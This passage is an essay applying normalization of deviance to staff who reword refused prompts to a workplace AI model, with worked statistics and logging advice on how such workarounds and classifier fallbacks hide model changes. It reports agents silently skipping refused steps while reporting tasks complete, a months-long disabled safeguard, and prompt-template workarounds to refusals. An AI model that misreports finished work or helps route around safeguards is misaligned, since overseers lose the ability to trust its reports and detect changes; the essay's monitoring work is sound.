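The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its seven astronauts. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of a booster rocket. A presidential commission found that NASA had flown with O-ring damage for years, and that the night before the launch its managers had overruled engineers worried about the cold. The public came to believe that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to stay on schedule.

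Vaughan started from the same belief. She recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (2004) that she chose the case as an example of misconduct and discovered only in the 13th month of the project that the supposed violations had followed NASA's rules. In 1985, for example, NASA put a "launch constraint" on the boosters, which required an extra review, and a manager then waived it before every flight until Challenger. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document recording that the review had taken place and allowing an exception, but the commission took "waived" to mean "ignored".

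In NASA's archived records, Vaughan found a sequence that repeated launch after launch. Engineers found damage on a returned booster and treated it as a possible danger. They analyzed it and concluded that if the first O-ring failed, a second would back it up, so engineers and managers together recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. After the shuttle flew again and came back, they used the damage they had accepted as the standard for judging the next flight.

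Vaughan (1997) writes in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* that the first of these decisions was the critical one. Engineers had originally expected no damage. Once they had accepted some, they could judge new damage against the old. Each decision seemed correct and unremarkable, and the people making them didn't notice that they were accepting more and more risk.

The warning signs were also hard to read. After some repairs, several flights came back undamaged, which suggested that the repairs had worked. The worst damage up to that point came in January 1985, after three nights of around 20 degrees Fahrenheit. Engineers had no proof that the cold had caused it, and they thought such weather was unlikely to recur in Florida. By mid-1985 the O-rings were eroding on every flight. Even this seemed reassuring, because the engineers had introduced a new way of positioning the rings and expected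 it to cause some erosion.

NASA's four-level review before each launch was supposed to catch such problems. At the lowest level, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, Vaughan found, the material had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data had disappeared. She calls this structural secrecy. The way NASA divided up its work kept the people responsible for oversight from seeing how serious the problem was, without anyone having to hide anything.

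The engineers who objected the night before the launch had repeatedly recommended flying with damaged O-rings. Vaughan argues that following every procedure had convinced them they had done everything they could for safety. She concludes that the cause was conformity rather than misconduct, so replacing a few managers would not have fixed it.

### Drift without a decision

Unlike the risks at NASA, which someone signed for, most workplace habits form without anyone deciding anything. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a model that fits these habits better. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The organization fails economically if it crosses the first, the workload becomes unbearable past the second, and the work is no longer safe past the third.

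People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. But management pushes for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort, so work drifts away from the first two boundaries and toward the safety boundary.

This movement may go unnoticed, because hazardous systems usually have several defenses and breaching one has no visible effect. How close one person is to an accident also depends on what other people have done to the other defenses. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. People in different departments had each tried to save money or time, and none could easily see how their choices combined. Similarly, an investigator who rewords a question can't see whether the IT department has stopped testing the assistant or the supplier has stopped passing on the provider's notices.

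Rasmussen doesn't think a broken rule is a reliable sign of danger, because workers never follow rules to the letter. He points out that when civil servants want to disrupt their own offices, they do it by following every rule exactly.

Safety researchers call this difference the gap between work as imagined and work as done. The people who write procedures can't foresee every situation, so workers fill in the rest. The overview *Rasmussen and practical drift* includes an account of the gap by Scott Snook, a former military engineer who studied how US fighter jets shot down two US helicopters over Iraq in 1994. In his view, practice slowly separates from written procedure as each shortcut that works becomes "legitimized through unremarkable repetition". The insurer imagines that a fraud investigator asks a plain question and stops to think if the AI refuses, but in practice the refusal just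 delays her by a minute.

### How a rewording could spread at the insurer

In a hypothetical case, an investigator asks an AI about staged accidents and gets a refusal, so she tries a more general wording and gets an answer. A colleague who has the same trouble copies her wording. When half the team is using it, the team leader saves it as a prompt template with blanks for case details. An investigator who joins six months later receives the template on her first day and learns it as the way to ask.

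| Step | NASA's boosters | The imaginary insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | Damage to a seal that engineers expected to stay intact | A refusal of a question the assistant used to answer |
| Review | An engineering analysis | A quick word with a colleague |
| Acceptance | A signed judgment that the risk is acceptable | Nobody pursues the refusal |
| Success | The shuttle returns | The case closes |
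| New baseline | The accepted damage becomes the standard for the next flight | The new wording becomes the team's template |

Vaughan used "normalized" for the way NASA reinterpreted evidence that the boosters were not performing as predicted. At the insurer, the closer match is the assistant no longer answering questions it used to answer, rather than the rewording investigators use to cope with this. Even if each investigator were right to reword every question, the department would still have normalized a deviation once nobody found the refusals odd.

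The template probably matters more than the earlier steps. The investigator who invented the wording remembers the refusal, and the colleague who copied it has at least heard about it. The newcomer has only the wording, and because it works, she may never see a refusal. If the assistant later refuses the template too, she will probably reword it rather than return to the plain question, much as NASA compared new damage with old damage.

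Newcomers don't necessarily correct such habits. In *System Effects*, Vaughan writes that people who join an organization may object to a practice at first but go along with it once they learn the reasoning and hear that "this is the way we do it here". At the insurer, newcomers may find just a document in a shared folder, with no reasoning behind the practice.

There is some evidence that tips about AI spread in this informal way. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), an interview study of how people learn to use generative AI at work, found that they often learned through casual conversation. One participant said that a team learns a tool's strengths faster when several people try it and compare results. Some participants shared what they knew partly to make AI use seem normal. One urged her supervisor to promote AI to his own bosses because their approval would make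 her work easier. She also checked her AI-assisted work with him, so sharing can inform supervisors as well as coworkers. However, these accounts are about AI tips in general, and people might share ways around refusals less openly.

### Who has applied the idea to AI

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an essay applying Vaughan's concept to AI products. According to Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, which quotes the essay at length, Rehberger worries about companies that trust models' output. Models don't follow instructions consistently, and an attacker can hide instructions in the material a model reads (indirect prompt injection). Companies increasingly let a model's output trigger consequential actions anyway, and they relax or skip human checks because "it worked last time". Rehberger argues that they are confusing the absence of a successful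 attack with good security.

His essay is about overreliance on a model's output, not refusals. An investigator who dismisses every refusal has nearly the opposite problem, since she trusts the model too little. But she and the companies both treat the fact that nothing has gone wrong as proof that a practice is safe.

Academic work has focused on the companies that build AI. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) compare the Challenger disaster with the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX jets in 2018 and 2019. They identify four mechanisms: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. They argue that leading AI companies show all four, but concede that much of their evidence would look the same if the companies were simply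 learning under difficult conditions.

Their account of Three Mile Island comes closest to the insurer's situation. The reactor's operators had become used to handling small faults without reporting or analyzing them, because they could not treat every fault as a crisis. Information about the reactor's problems never reached the people who could have acted on it. When several faults combined in a way nobody had trained for, the operators misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor. An insurer will likewise have to let some refusals go without investigation. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that scholars more often attribute the accident to the reactor's complexity, and they offer their reading as an addition to that explanation.

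McLoughlin's *Living Above The Algorithm* (2026), a review of 46 papers on AI, normalization and ethics, lists several theories besides Vaughan's of how practices become normal. One, normalization process theory, describes how people make sense of a new practice, commit to it, carry it out and evaluate it, without assuming the practice is bad. It may better suit a template that simply helps investigators get legitimate answers. McLoughlin also warns against mistaking what is normal for what is legitimate, a mistake a busy team could easily make about a template everyone uses.

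In medicine, the framework *MDEF-AI* predicts that doctors who rarely see a model make things up will gradually become less skeptical of it. This prediction is theoretical and, like Rehberger's essay, concerns trust in a model's answers rather than workarounds to refusals. No known study has followed a refusal workaround as it spread from one employee to a whole team.

### Is it really deviance?

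Calling a workaround "deviance" presumes a valid rule, and an investigator who rewords a question after a false refusal may not have broken one. Two safety researchers discussed in *Rasmussen and practical drift* would probably defend her. Sidney Dekker argues that departures from procedure precede safe outcomes as often as accidents, but people notice them mainly when they investigate an accident. Erik Hollnagel thinks variation in how people work usually leads to success, because it is how they learn to handle uncertainty.

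This is a good reason not to call the investigators deviant, and punishing them for rewording their requests would probably be a mistake. The insurer still has reason for concern, though, because the assistant's behavior has changed.

Another difficulty is that prompt habits are unofficial and undocumented, unlike the normalization at NASA. Vaughan could trace nearly a decade of NASA's decisions because engineers had to write them down. At the insurer, nobody signs a waiver, and nobody with authority accepts the risk. Knowing they had followed every procedure reassured NASA's engineers, but the investigators lack that reassurance. Rasmussen's model therefore explains the early stages of the insurer's case better than Vaughan's does.

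The Columbia disaster is a closer parallel than Challenger. Columbia broke up in 2003 after a piece of foam from its fuel tank struck it during launch. NASA had seen foam damage on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, and classified it as a maintenance problem. In a note to *System Effects*, Vaughan points out that concern about the O-rings produced a trail of memos before the Challenger disaster, but the foam produced none, even as the problem got worse. Engineers have little reason to write a worried memo about something they regard as a nuisance, and most investigators presumably regard refusals the same way.

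The template's record of working hundreds of times, which investigators could also cite in its defense, is weak evidence about rare harms. The space shuttle completed 24 flights before the Challenger disaster. If every flight carried the same risk, those 24 successes would still be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a risk as high as 12 percent per flight. By the same calculation, 500 reworded questions without a harmful result can't rule out a harm rate of 0.6 percent, or about three in every 500. The calculation also assumes that someone would notice any harm, but an investigator may never find out that a bad answer led her to suspect an honest claimant.

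However, a harmless habit would produce the same run of successes. Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters, and say these cases show how drift works but can't show how often it ends in failure. They cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalization in all five industries it covered, from health care to oil and gas. But researchers seldom look for normalized deviance in organizations where nothing has gone wrong, so the review can't show how many such organizations drift safely for decades.

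### What would count as evidence of drift

To show drift, the insurer would need to compare its practice at two or more times with something that stayed fixed, such as the plain question investigators asked when the company approved the assistant. A large number of workarounds does not show drift by itself. The Dutch study of barcode scanning, for example, measured how common workarounds were, not whether they were spreading or changing.

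Dated versions of the template would help show whether what the team accepts as normal has shifted. It would have if each version described the task a little less accurately than the last, and each edit followed a refusal of the previous version. It would also be a bad sign if investigators used the template for kinds of claims its author never had in mind, or if nobody could explain its wording. The most worrying evidence would be an investigator who automatically uses the template after a justified refusal, perhaps of a request that the insurer's own policy prohibits.

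The reasons for the edits also matter. Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test for the safety policies of AI companies. An organization that is learning should revise its policies when it gets new safety information, while one that is normalizing deviance should revise them in response to competition. At the insurer, edits would suggest learning if they followed an explanation from the supplier or a compliance review, and drift if they followed a jump in caseloads. A mixture would be hard to interpret, since the assistant's behavior might also change during a busy month.

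Even if every investigator used the template, some evidence would count against drift. For example, the team might have recorded which refusal prompted the template, and might still occasionally try the plain question to see whether the assistant will answer it again. The workaround would be routine, but the team would still remember that the assistant's behavior had changed.

Investigators, like the Australian nurses, may no longer recognize their own workarounds, so a survey alone may not reveal much. Vaughan had similar doubts about a survey of NASA's culture after the Columbia disaster. She recommended adding outside observers who stay long enough to attend meetings, read documents and hear casual conversations. A small insurer might get some of the same benefit by asking new investigators in their first week which parts of the template seem strange.

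## How do workarounds hide a change in the model?

An investigator at the insurer who gets a new kind of refusal is the first person who could report that the assistant has changed. Once she rewords her question and gets an answer, she has little reason to report anything. The assistant still behaves differently, but the usual signs of trouble, such as complaints and unfinished work, mostly disappear.

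No study has measured how much workarounds delay an organization in noticing a change in the model, but a worked example can show what the delay depends on.

### The insurer's figures

All the figures in this example are invented. The insurer's 200 fraud and security staff send the assistant 4,000 requests a day, counting a reworded question as part of the original request. The assistant normally refuses 2 percent of them, or 80 a day. Then the provider changes something, and the refusal rate rises to 3 percent, or 120 a day. Staff get an answer to 85 percent of the refused requests by rewording them, and they report one in ten of the rest to compliance.

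Before the change, employees get answers to 68 of the 80 refused requests by rewording them, and 12 go unanswered. Afterward, they get answers to 102 of 120, and 18 go unanswered. The share of all requests that eventually get an answer falls only from 99.7 to 99.55 percent, which hardly anyone would notice on a chart. Reports to compliance rise from 1.2 to 1.8 a day.

Compliance can judge whether a rise is real by comparing it with the standard deviation, which measures how much a number normally varies by chance. If each request is independent, the standard deviation of the daily refusals is √(4,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 8.9. The 40 extra refusals are about 4.5 standard deviations, far more than chance would plausibly produce, so anyone who counted refusals could spot the change in a day.

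The rise takes much longer to show in reports. For rare events, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the expected number. Over *n* days, compliance expects 1.2*n* reports and gets 1.8*n*, so the rise is 0.6*n* ÷ √(1.2*n*) standard deviations. This reaches three after 30 days, when compliance has received 54 reports instead of the usual 36. Three standard deviations is a reasonable threshold for an alarm, because checking a count every day would give a false alarm only about once in two years.

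| What someone counts | Before | After | Time until the rise reaches three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 80 a day | 120 a day | Less than a day |
| Requests never answered | 12 a day | 18 a day | 3 days |
| Reports to compliance | 1.2 a day | 1.8 a day | 30 days |

Counting unanswered requests would reveal the change in three days, but the insurer probably can't do this because an investigator who stops replying after a refusal may have finished the task elsewhere.

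Rewording causes only part of the 30-day delay. If it never worked, every refused request would go unanswered, reports would rise from 8 to 12 a day, and Compliance would need about four and a half days instead of 30. Under these assumptions, rewording makes the wait almost seven times as long, and the low reporting rate makes it ten times as long. The two effects are hard to separate in practice, because one reason staff don't report a refusal is that they got an answer by rewording.

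The results depend heavily on the guesses. If rewording worked only half the time, compliance would need nine days instead of 30 to notice the change. Refusals also tend to cluster, since an investigator may get several on the same case. If they came in groups of four, the standard deviation would double, and noticing the change from the refusal count would take about two days. The calculation assumes that compliance knows the normal rate and is looking for a rise. Without a record of past reports, nobody would recognize 1.8 a day as unusual.

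A stable overall figure can hide a large change in real systems too. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a study in which AI agents' accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of testing while the variety of their outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

### What a reviewer finds later

Suppose the insurer also keeps every conversation, and a compliance officer reads a sample three months later. She can find the refusals and the answers that followed, but the reworded questions may mislead her.

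Because models sometimes refuse more often when people say they are authorized, investigators may have learned to leave out their role and their case. Without those details, a question about how a fraud scheme works could have come from someone planning a fraud, so the compliance officer might open an inquiry into an honest investigator. After a few such mistakes, she might stop paying attention to questions with no stated purpose. An employee who really was helping a fraud ring would then be harder to notice.

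Leaving the purpose out of a question also makes it harder to tell whether the assistant has changed. The best evidence would be answers to the same question from before and after the change, but the investigators changed their wording in the same week that the assistant's behavior changed. If the answers have become vaguer since then, the cause could be a weaker model or vaguer questions.

When an investigator takes a task to another tool, the evidence is split between the two tools. The approved assistant's records end with a refusal, while the other tool's records contain what looks like an ordinary question and answer. The insurer could match the two sets of records if it controlled both tools, but it can't see into a personal account.

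After a while, the investigator may take such questions straight to the other tool, and then the approved assistant has no refusal to record. Its traffic would not fall enough to attract attention. If 60 questions a day moved elsewhere, the drop would be the same as if three of the 200 employees were on vacation.

### Templates and a falling count

Templates can reduce the number of refusals even as the assistant becomes stricter. Suppose half of the insurer's 4,000 daily requests now come through templates that the assistant never refuses. At the new rate of 3 percent, the assistant refuses 60 of the remaining 2,000 plain requests. The log therefore shows fewer refusals than the 80 a day it showed before the change, even though the refusal rate for plain requests has risen by half. If a third of requests came through templates, the log would show 80 refusals, the same as before.

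This assumes that templates replace plain requests at random. In practice, staff would write templates mainly for questions the assistant refuses. The remaining plain requests would be less sensitive, so the number of refusals would fall even further.

The timing could also mislead someone who checks the log every few months. Refusals would first rise to 120 a day, then gradually fall to 60 as the templates spread, which would look like a fault that the provider had found and fixed.

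Counting plain requests separately would expose the change. At the old rate, 2,000 plain requests would produce 40 refusals, so 60 is a rise of about 3.2 standard deviations in one day. But this works only if enough people still ask plainly. If nine in ten requests came through templates, the remaining 400 would produce 12 refusals instead of 8, and the rise would take more than four days to reach three standard deviations. If everyone used templates, there would be no refusals to count.

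Bajaj distinguishes failures that no available measurement could detect from failures that go unseen because nobody has set up the right measurement. Even a department that uses only templates has the second, more manageable kind of problem, since anyone there could still type the plain question and see what happens.

### Retries by software

Software can get past a refusal without any employee knowing there was one. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for developers, explains that once a company has set up fallback, the final response carries a refusal marker only if every model in the chain refuses.

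A company that counts refusal markers would therefore miss every blocked request that a later model answered. Suppose all of the insurer's refusals were classifier blocks and a second model answered nine in ten of them. The log would show a rise from 8 to 12 refusals a day instead of from 80 to 120. The insurer would need about four and a half days to spot the increase instead of one, even with someone reading the log.

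Responses normally include a separate marker where the models switched. But once a conversation has moved to the second model, later requests go directly to it, and their responses have no marker. If Fable's classifiers block a streamed reply, which appears piece by piece, before any text has arrived, the guide describes the retry as invisible. The usage record that comes with each response still lists which models handled the request, and Bricken and colleagues tell developers to rely on it. They also warn that statistics based on the model the company asked for will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs. An insurer that saves only questions and answers would lose the record of which model answered.

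AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, which makes refusals even easier to miss. At the insurer, one agent might collect the documents for a claim while another compares them and a third drafts a report. If a classifier blocks one agent's request, only that agent moves to the second model, so the report could combine the work of two models without the investigator knowing.

An agent may also skip the step that the model refused. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent could fail silently, leaving a computer system exposed while reporting the task complete. They didn't test this, and they assumed that agents can't rephrase or retry a request, but fallback software now retries requests for them. Whether the agent skips the step or the software retries the request, the employee may see only a finished task.

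Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that Claude agents had refused parts of an assigned task without their operators noticing, according to a news item on the trading platform Webull. A manual review found the refusals three days later. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the disclosure, says that the dashboard looked healthy throughout and nobody had opened the agents' notebook. This is the closest documented case to an unnoticed workplace refusal, and it happened at a company that builds AI systems and studies their failures. However, the case involved a single task, so it doesn't show operators missing a change in how often the model refused.

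In February 2026, OpenAI rerouted some programming requests without visibly refusing them. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers checked requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, a new coding model at the time, for suspicious cybersecurity activity and sent risky ones to the less capable GPT-5.2. API request logs showed which model had answered, but at first only an early test version of one Codex program displayed a notice of the switch. OpenAI promised to add notices to its other programs within days.

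Some users found out anyway. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, someone posted a technical record from February 12 that listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. The user wrote that the difference in quality was now quickly noticeable. An attentive expert can therefore detect a silent switch, at least when the models differ enough, but an investigator who asks for a two-paragraph summary might not notice it.

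### When a safeguard disappears

The assistant could also become less strict, and workarounds can hide that change even better. Suppose the insurer prohibits investigators from using claimants' social media posts to guess at their health, and the assistant has always refused such requests. After an update, it starts to comply. An investigator who gets what she asked for is unlikely to report that the assistant complied.

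Employees who used a template to get around the old refusals wouldn't notice the change, because the template worked before the update and still works. The people most likely to notice are those who still ask plainly and expect a refusal, and templates reduce their number.

A log of refusals is less useful here. Suppose ten of the original 80 daily refusals enforced the rule about health. If the model stopped making those refusals, the count would fall to 70, a drop of only about 1.1 standard deviations, and it would take a week of counts for the drop to reach three. If the same update also caused ten new refusals of fraud questions, the total would stay at 80.

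A manager who did notice the fall in refusals would probably welcome it, since fewer refusals can mean that the classifier has become more accurate, as apparently happened with Fable 5.2. But the manager can't tell from the total alone whether the classifier has improved or stopped working.

A missing safeguard can go unnoticed for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure on the platforms that outside contractors use to give Anthropic feedback on its models. Anthropic introduced models with bioweapon classifiers in May 2025, but the classifiers didn't run on any traffic from these platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and recording of suspicious requests, so finding the problem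 later required going back to the raw conversations.

Anthropic then had a model search the conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The failure seems to have done little harm, but Anthropic was more worried about what the failure implied, and wrote that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

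Employee workarounds were not involved in this failure. These platforms also lacked the classifiers from the start, so the contractors had no earlier blocks to compare with. But the case shows that tens of thousands of people can use a system for eleven months before the company responsible finds out that a safeguard is missing.

People sometimes complain when a safeguard fails. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a fault in Copilot Chat, Microsoft's workplace assistant. Companies had set a policy to stop it from processing emails labeled confidential, but it still used those in the Sent Items or Drafts folders. Customers first reported this on January 21, 2026, and Microsoft identified a coding error in an advisory on February 3. These customers had set a clear rule and could see confidential material in the answers,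 whereas an investigator who gets a useful guess about a claimant's health may not know that the assistant used to refuse.

### Changes that people noticed late

AI providers have documented several faults that took weeks to trace. These cases show how a change in a model can stay hidden, but they don't prove that workarounds hide it, because no known account cites employee workarounds to refusals as a cause.

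Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the most detailed account, covering August and September 2025. On August 5, a fault began sending about 0.8 percent of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. Users started complaining within days, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. A routine adjustment on August 29 made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. The company had begun investigating by late August and corrected the fault on September 4.

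Anthropic's tests had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. An employee who rewords a refused question hides the fault in a similar way, because the result is good and shows no sign of it. The problem also affected users unevenly. Someone who reached the wrong server was likely to reach it again with the next message, while other people saw nothing unusual. At the insurer, too, one team could have constant trouble while another thinks the assistant works fine.

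In the same episode, a workaround by engineers hid a fault. In December 2024, Anthropic found that some of its hardware occasionally dropped the most probable next word when the model should have chosen it, and engineers added a patch to work around the problem. In August 2025 they removed the patch, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in how the system searched for the most probable words. The engineers at least had a record of the patch, unlike an investigator who inherits an unexplained template.

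In the spring of 2026, three changes made Claude Code worse for some users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company reduced the model's default level of reasoning on March 4, introduced a bug on March 26 that made the model forget its earlier reasoning, and added an instruction on April 16 to keep answers short. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the instruction, but a broader set of tests later found a 3 percent drop in one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

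In both episodes, reports from users helped Anthropic find the cause. The company particularly thanked people who had sent feedback through the product or posted specific examples that it could reproduce. Workarounds tend to suppress these reports. If more users had quietly reworded their requests or switched tools, Anthropic would presumably have taken longer to find the cause, though neither account gives the number who did.

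Evidence about AI failures in general is less reliable. Bajaj examined 36 incidents from public sources such as court documents and regulatory filings, and classified 53 percent as silent, meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. One example is a March 2023 change in GPT-4's coding style and how it followed instructions. Developers reported it on forums after about 168 hours, which is exactly a week and so probably an estimate. Public incidents are also a skewed sample, because they exclude failures that nobody discovers. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, warn that companies may discover a change in a model weeks after it starts, but they offer this as professional advice rather than a measurement.

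Good records don't guarantee that anyone will look at them. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reviews Anthropic's August 2026 disclosures, points out that the company ran an evaluation in which its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times. The company didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. The insurer could similarly have a complete log of 120 refusals a day and learn nothing from it if no one reviews it.

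### Reasons the concealment may matter less

A provider may see the retries even if the insurer doesn't. Requests pass through the provider's systems, and a provider with millions of users can detect a small rise in refusals much faster than an insurer with 200 users. OpenAI, for example, looks for suspicious cybersecurity activity in the requests businesses send through its API. So the provider may already know that its assistant is refusing more fraud questions.

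However, OpenAI monitors for misuse, not for legitimate work that its models have stopped supporting. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can read conversations, particularly ones that users haven't reported, and the company says this made the 2025 faults harder to investigate. A provider also can't see a task that an investigator finishes with a competitor's tool, and what the provider does learn may never reach the insurer.

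Rewording may also add information that the original question lacked. In that case, the refusal came from a poorly written request, and there may be no change in the model to hide. Poorly written requests probably explain some of the insurer's original 80 refusals, and training employees could reduce them. They don't easily explain 40 more, because 200 people would have had to start writing worse questions in the same week. A more plausible explanation on the insurer's side is a new type of case or attachment, which compliance could check for before blaming the provider.

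Many hidden changes are also harmless. In the worked example, investigators get past 34 of the 40 extra refusals each day by rewording their requests. If each rewording takes a minute, the whole department loses 34 minutes a day and six more requests go unanswered. Compliance staff could easily spend more time examining such a change than the investigators lose to it.

A stronger reason to investigate is that the provider may have retrained the model rather than adjusted a filter, and retraining could also have changed the quality of the answers. An investigator can't tell from a refusal which of these happened, and the insurer can ask the supplier only if it knows that something has changed. No known study has measured how often a change in refusals comes with a change in answer quality, so it is unclear how many of these hidden changes would be worth finding.

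## What should an organization log and test?

The insurer can look for hidden changes in the assistant by reviewing records of what staff ask it and by repeating a fixed set of test questions. The records show which refusals interrupt real work. The test questions can reveal a change even after staff have learned to avoid the assistant's refusals.

### What to record about a refusal

A useful log has an entry for every refusal, including those where another model then answered.

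| Field | Where the insurer can get it | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The assistant's software | Whether refusals in different teams began together |
| Tool | The assistant's software | Whether one product or all of them changed |
| Model requested | The request | What staff thought they were using |
| Model that answered | The response | Whether a substitute did the work |
| Refusal category | The response | Which safeguard was responsible |
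| Task type | The team, the template or a short menu | Which kind of work is affected |
| Outcome | The final response and any retry | Whether the employee got an answer |

Anthropic's API supplies most of these fields. When a classifier blocks a request, the response includes the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category. The five categories are cyber harm, biological harm, building competing AI models, extracting the model's reasoning, and general harms. The category comes with a written explanation, but Anthropic warns that its wording can change, so a program should store the category rather than search the explanation for phrases.

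The categories also change. In June 2026, Bricken and colleagues listed only three, which did not include general harms or competing models. If the insurer's log showed a jump in blocks labeled as general harms after June, the cause might be that Anthropic had started to label blocks that previously had no category.

The insurer has to supply the task type itself because no refusal category is specific to fraud. If refusals in the general harms category doubled, the insurer could use the task type to check whether nearly all of them came from staged-accident cases.

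The software should write the log entry as soon as the response arrives. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or rephrase the refused message before the conversation continues, because otherwise the refusals will continue. A company that rebuilds its log from saved conversations could therefore find no trace of the refused question.

### Which model answered?

The insurer needs to log both the model staff requested and the model that answered. Suppose staff send 1,000 requests to Fable 5, the classifiers block 50 of them, and Opus 4.8 answers all 50. If the log records only the requested model, it will show 1,000 answers from Fable and no refusals, and compliance will blame Fable if the 50 answers from Opus are worse. If it records only the answering model, staff will appear to have chosen Opus for those 50 requests.

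When a substitute model answers a request that the first model refused, Anthropic's API returns the same stop reason as for any other completed answer. But the refusal is recorded in a content marker, which names both models and the refusal category, and in the usage record, which lists every attempt. The usage record labels the substitute's attempt "fallback_message" even if the substitute also refused, so the log should include the stop reason alongside this label.

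The usage record is more reliable than the marker, which is missing from later answers once a conversation has moved to a substitute. The June guide also described some streamed replies as unmarked, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, those replies start with a marker. Either description could be out of date for a company's setup, so the company should test what its own software receives.

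One block can lead to many answers from the substitute model. If an analyst's first question triggers a block and she asks ten more in the same conversation, the log may contain one refusal and eleven answers from Opus. Anthropic keeps a record of the switch for about an hour, so an analyst who returns after a longer break could trigger a second block without raising a new subject. Compliance should count blocked attempts separately from the substitute's answers, or long conversations will distort the figures.

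When the substitute model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the API returns the refusal without trying it, so a busy server can also look like a stricter safeguard. In these cases the response names a model to retry directly, and an organization that logs this field can separate these refusals from others.

Other services need slightly different records. On Amazon's Bedrock, AWS documents the same stop reason and category for Fable 5, but the customer's software sends the retry. The refusal and the answer are therefore separate responses, and the insurer would need a shared identifier to connect them. For OpenAI's models, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, recommends a field for the model that generated the response. This field would show a switch between models but not a change to a filter in front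 of the same model.

### What administrators can see

An AI product's built-in audit log may not contain all this. Anthropic offers business customers an Activity Feed, which records actions such as signing in, starting a chat or uploading a file. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* lists the fields common to every entry, including who acted, when, and what kind of action it was. Those fields don't include which model was used or whether it refused, though some kinds of entry have extra fields. A separate audit log export covers the past 180 days and, as Anthropic notes, identifies chats by a code, without their titles or content.

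Companies on the Claude Enterprise plan can retrieve the conversations themselves with a special key. But according to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, this doesn't work for software that calls Claude with an ordinary API key. The insurer's assistant comes from a supplier, which probably built it that way. If so, the supplier's logs may be the only detailed record, and the insurer would have to ask for them.

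Full transcripts also have gaps that matter for refusals. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* explains that transcripts of sessions on employees' computers leave out images and the system prompt, which contains the assistant's standing instructions. If a screenshot of a phishing email triggered a block, a compliance officer would see only a placeholder for the image. She also couldn't see whether the IT department had changed the system prompt. When a user deletes a chat, it stays on the list but its content is gone.

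Activity recording captures only what happens after the company turns it on. An insurer that waits until investigators complain to turn it on will have no record of normal activity to compare with.

### Finding retry pairs

A retry pair is a request the assistant refuses and a similar one, sent soon after by the same user, that it answers. It is the most direct sign that a user reworded a request. A simple rule would flag such a pair if the requests were sent within ten minutes of each other and a program rated their texts at least 70 percent similar. Both thresholds are illustrative, and no known study has tested such a rule on workplace records.

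The rule will flag some innocent pairs of requests. Investigators ask many similar questions about one case, so an investigator who gives up on a refused question and moves on to the next may look like they reworded it. The rule can't distinguish a workaround from an honest clarification. It will miss a retry after lunch, a retry by a colleague, a thorough rewording, or a task split into pieces that look nothing like the original. It will also miss every retry in a tool whose records the insurer hasn't connected to the assistant's.

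Answered requests provide a baseline for how often employees make similar requests in the normal course of work. Suppose a similar, answered request follows 70 percent of refusals within ten minutes, but also follows 25 percent of answered requests. If a similar request would have followed 25 percent of refusals anyway, refusals prompted a retry in another 45 percent of cases. That is 60 percent of the 75 percent of refusals that no similar request would normally have followed. Someone should still read a sample of flagged pairs, and a sample of refusals the rule didn't flag, to estimate how often it flags ordinary follow-ups and how often it misses retries.

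Organizations should separately analyze pairs in which the assistant refuses a question and soon after answers the same question in identical words, since the wording can't explain the difference. Many such pairs would suggest that refusals are partly random, and that some investigators who credit their rewording were just lucky.

Retry pairs can also help with budgeting. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes calculating the cost of a request as the sum of the costs of running the model, retries, human review and the expected damage from failures. By this measure, a cheap model can cost more per completed task than an expensive one if staff have to repeat their requests. The paper offers a framework but doesn't measure retries in a real company.

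### Testing with reference prompts

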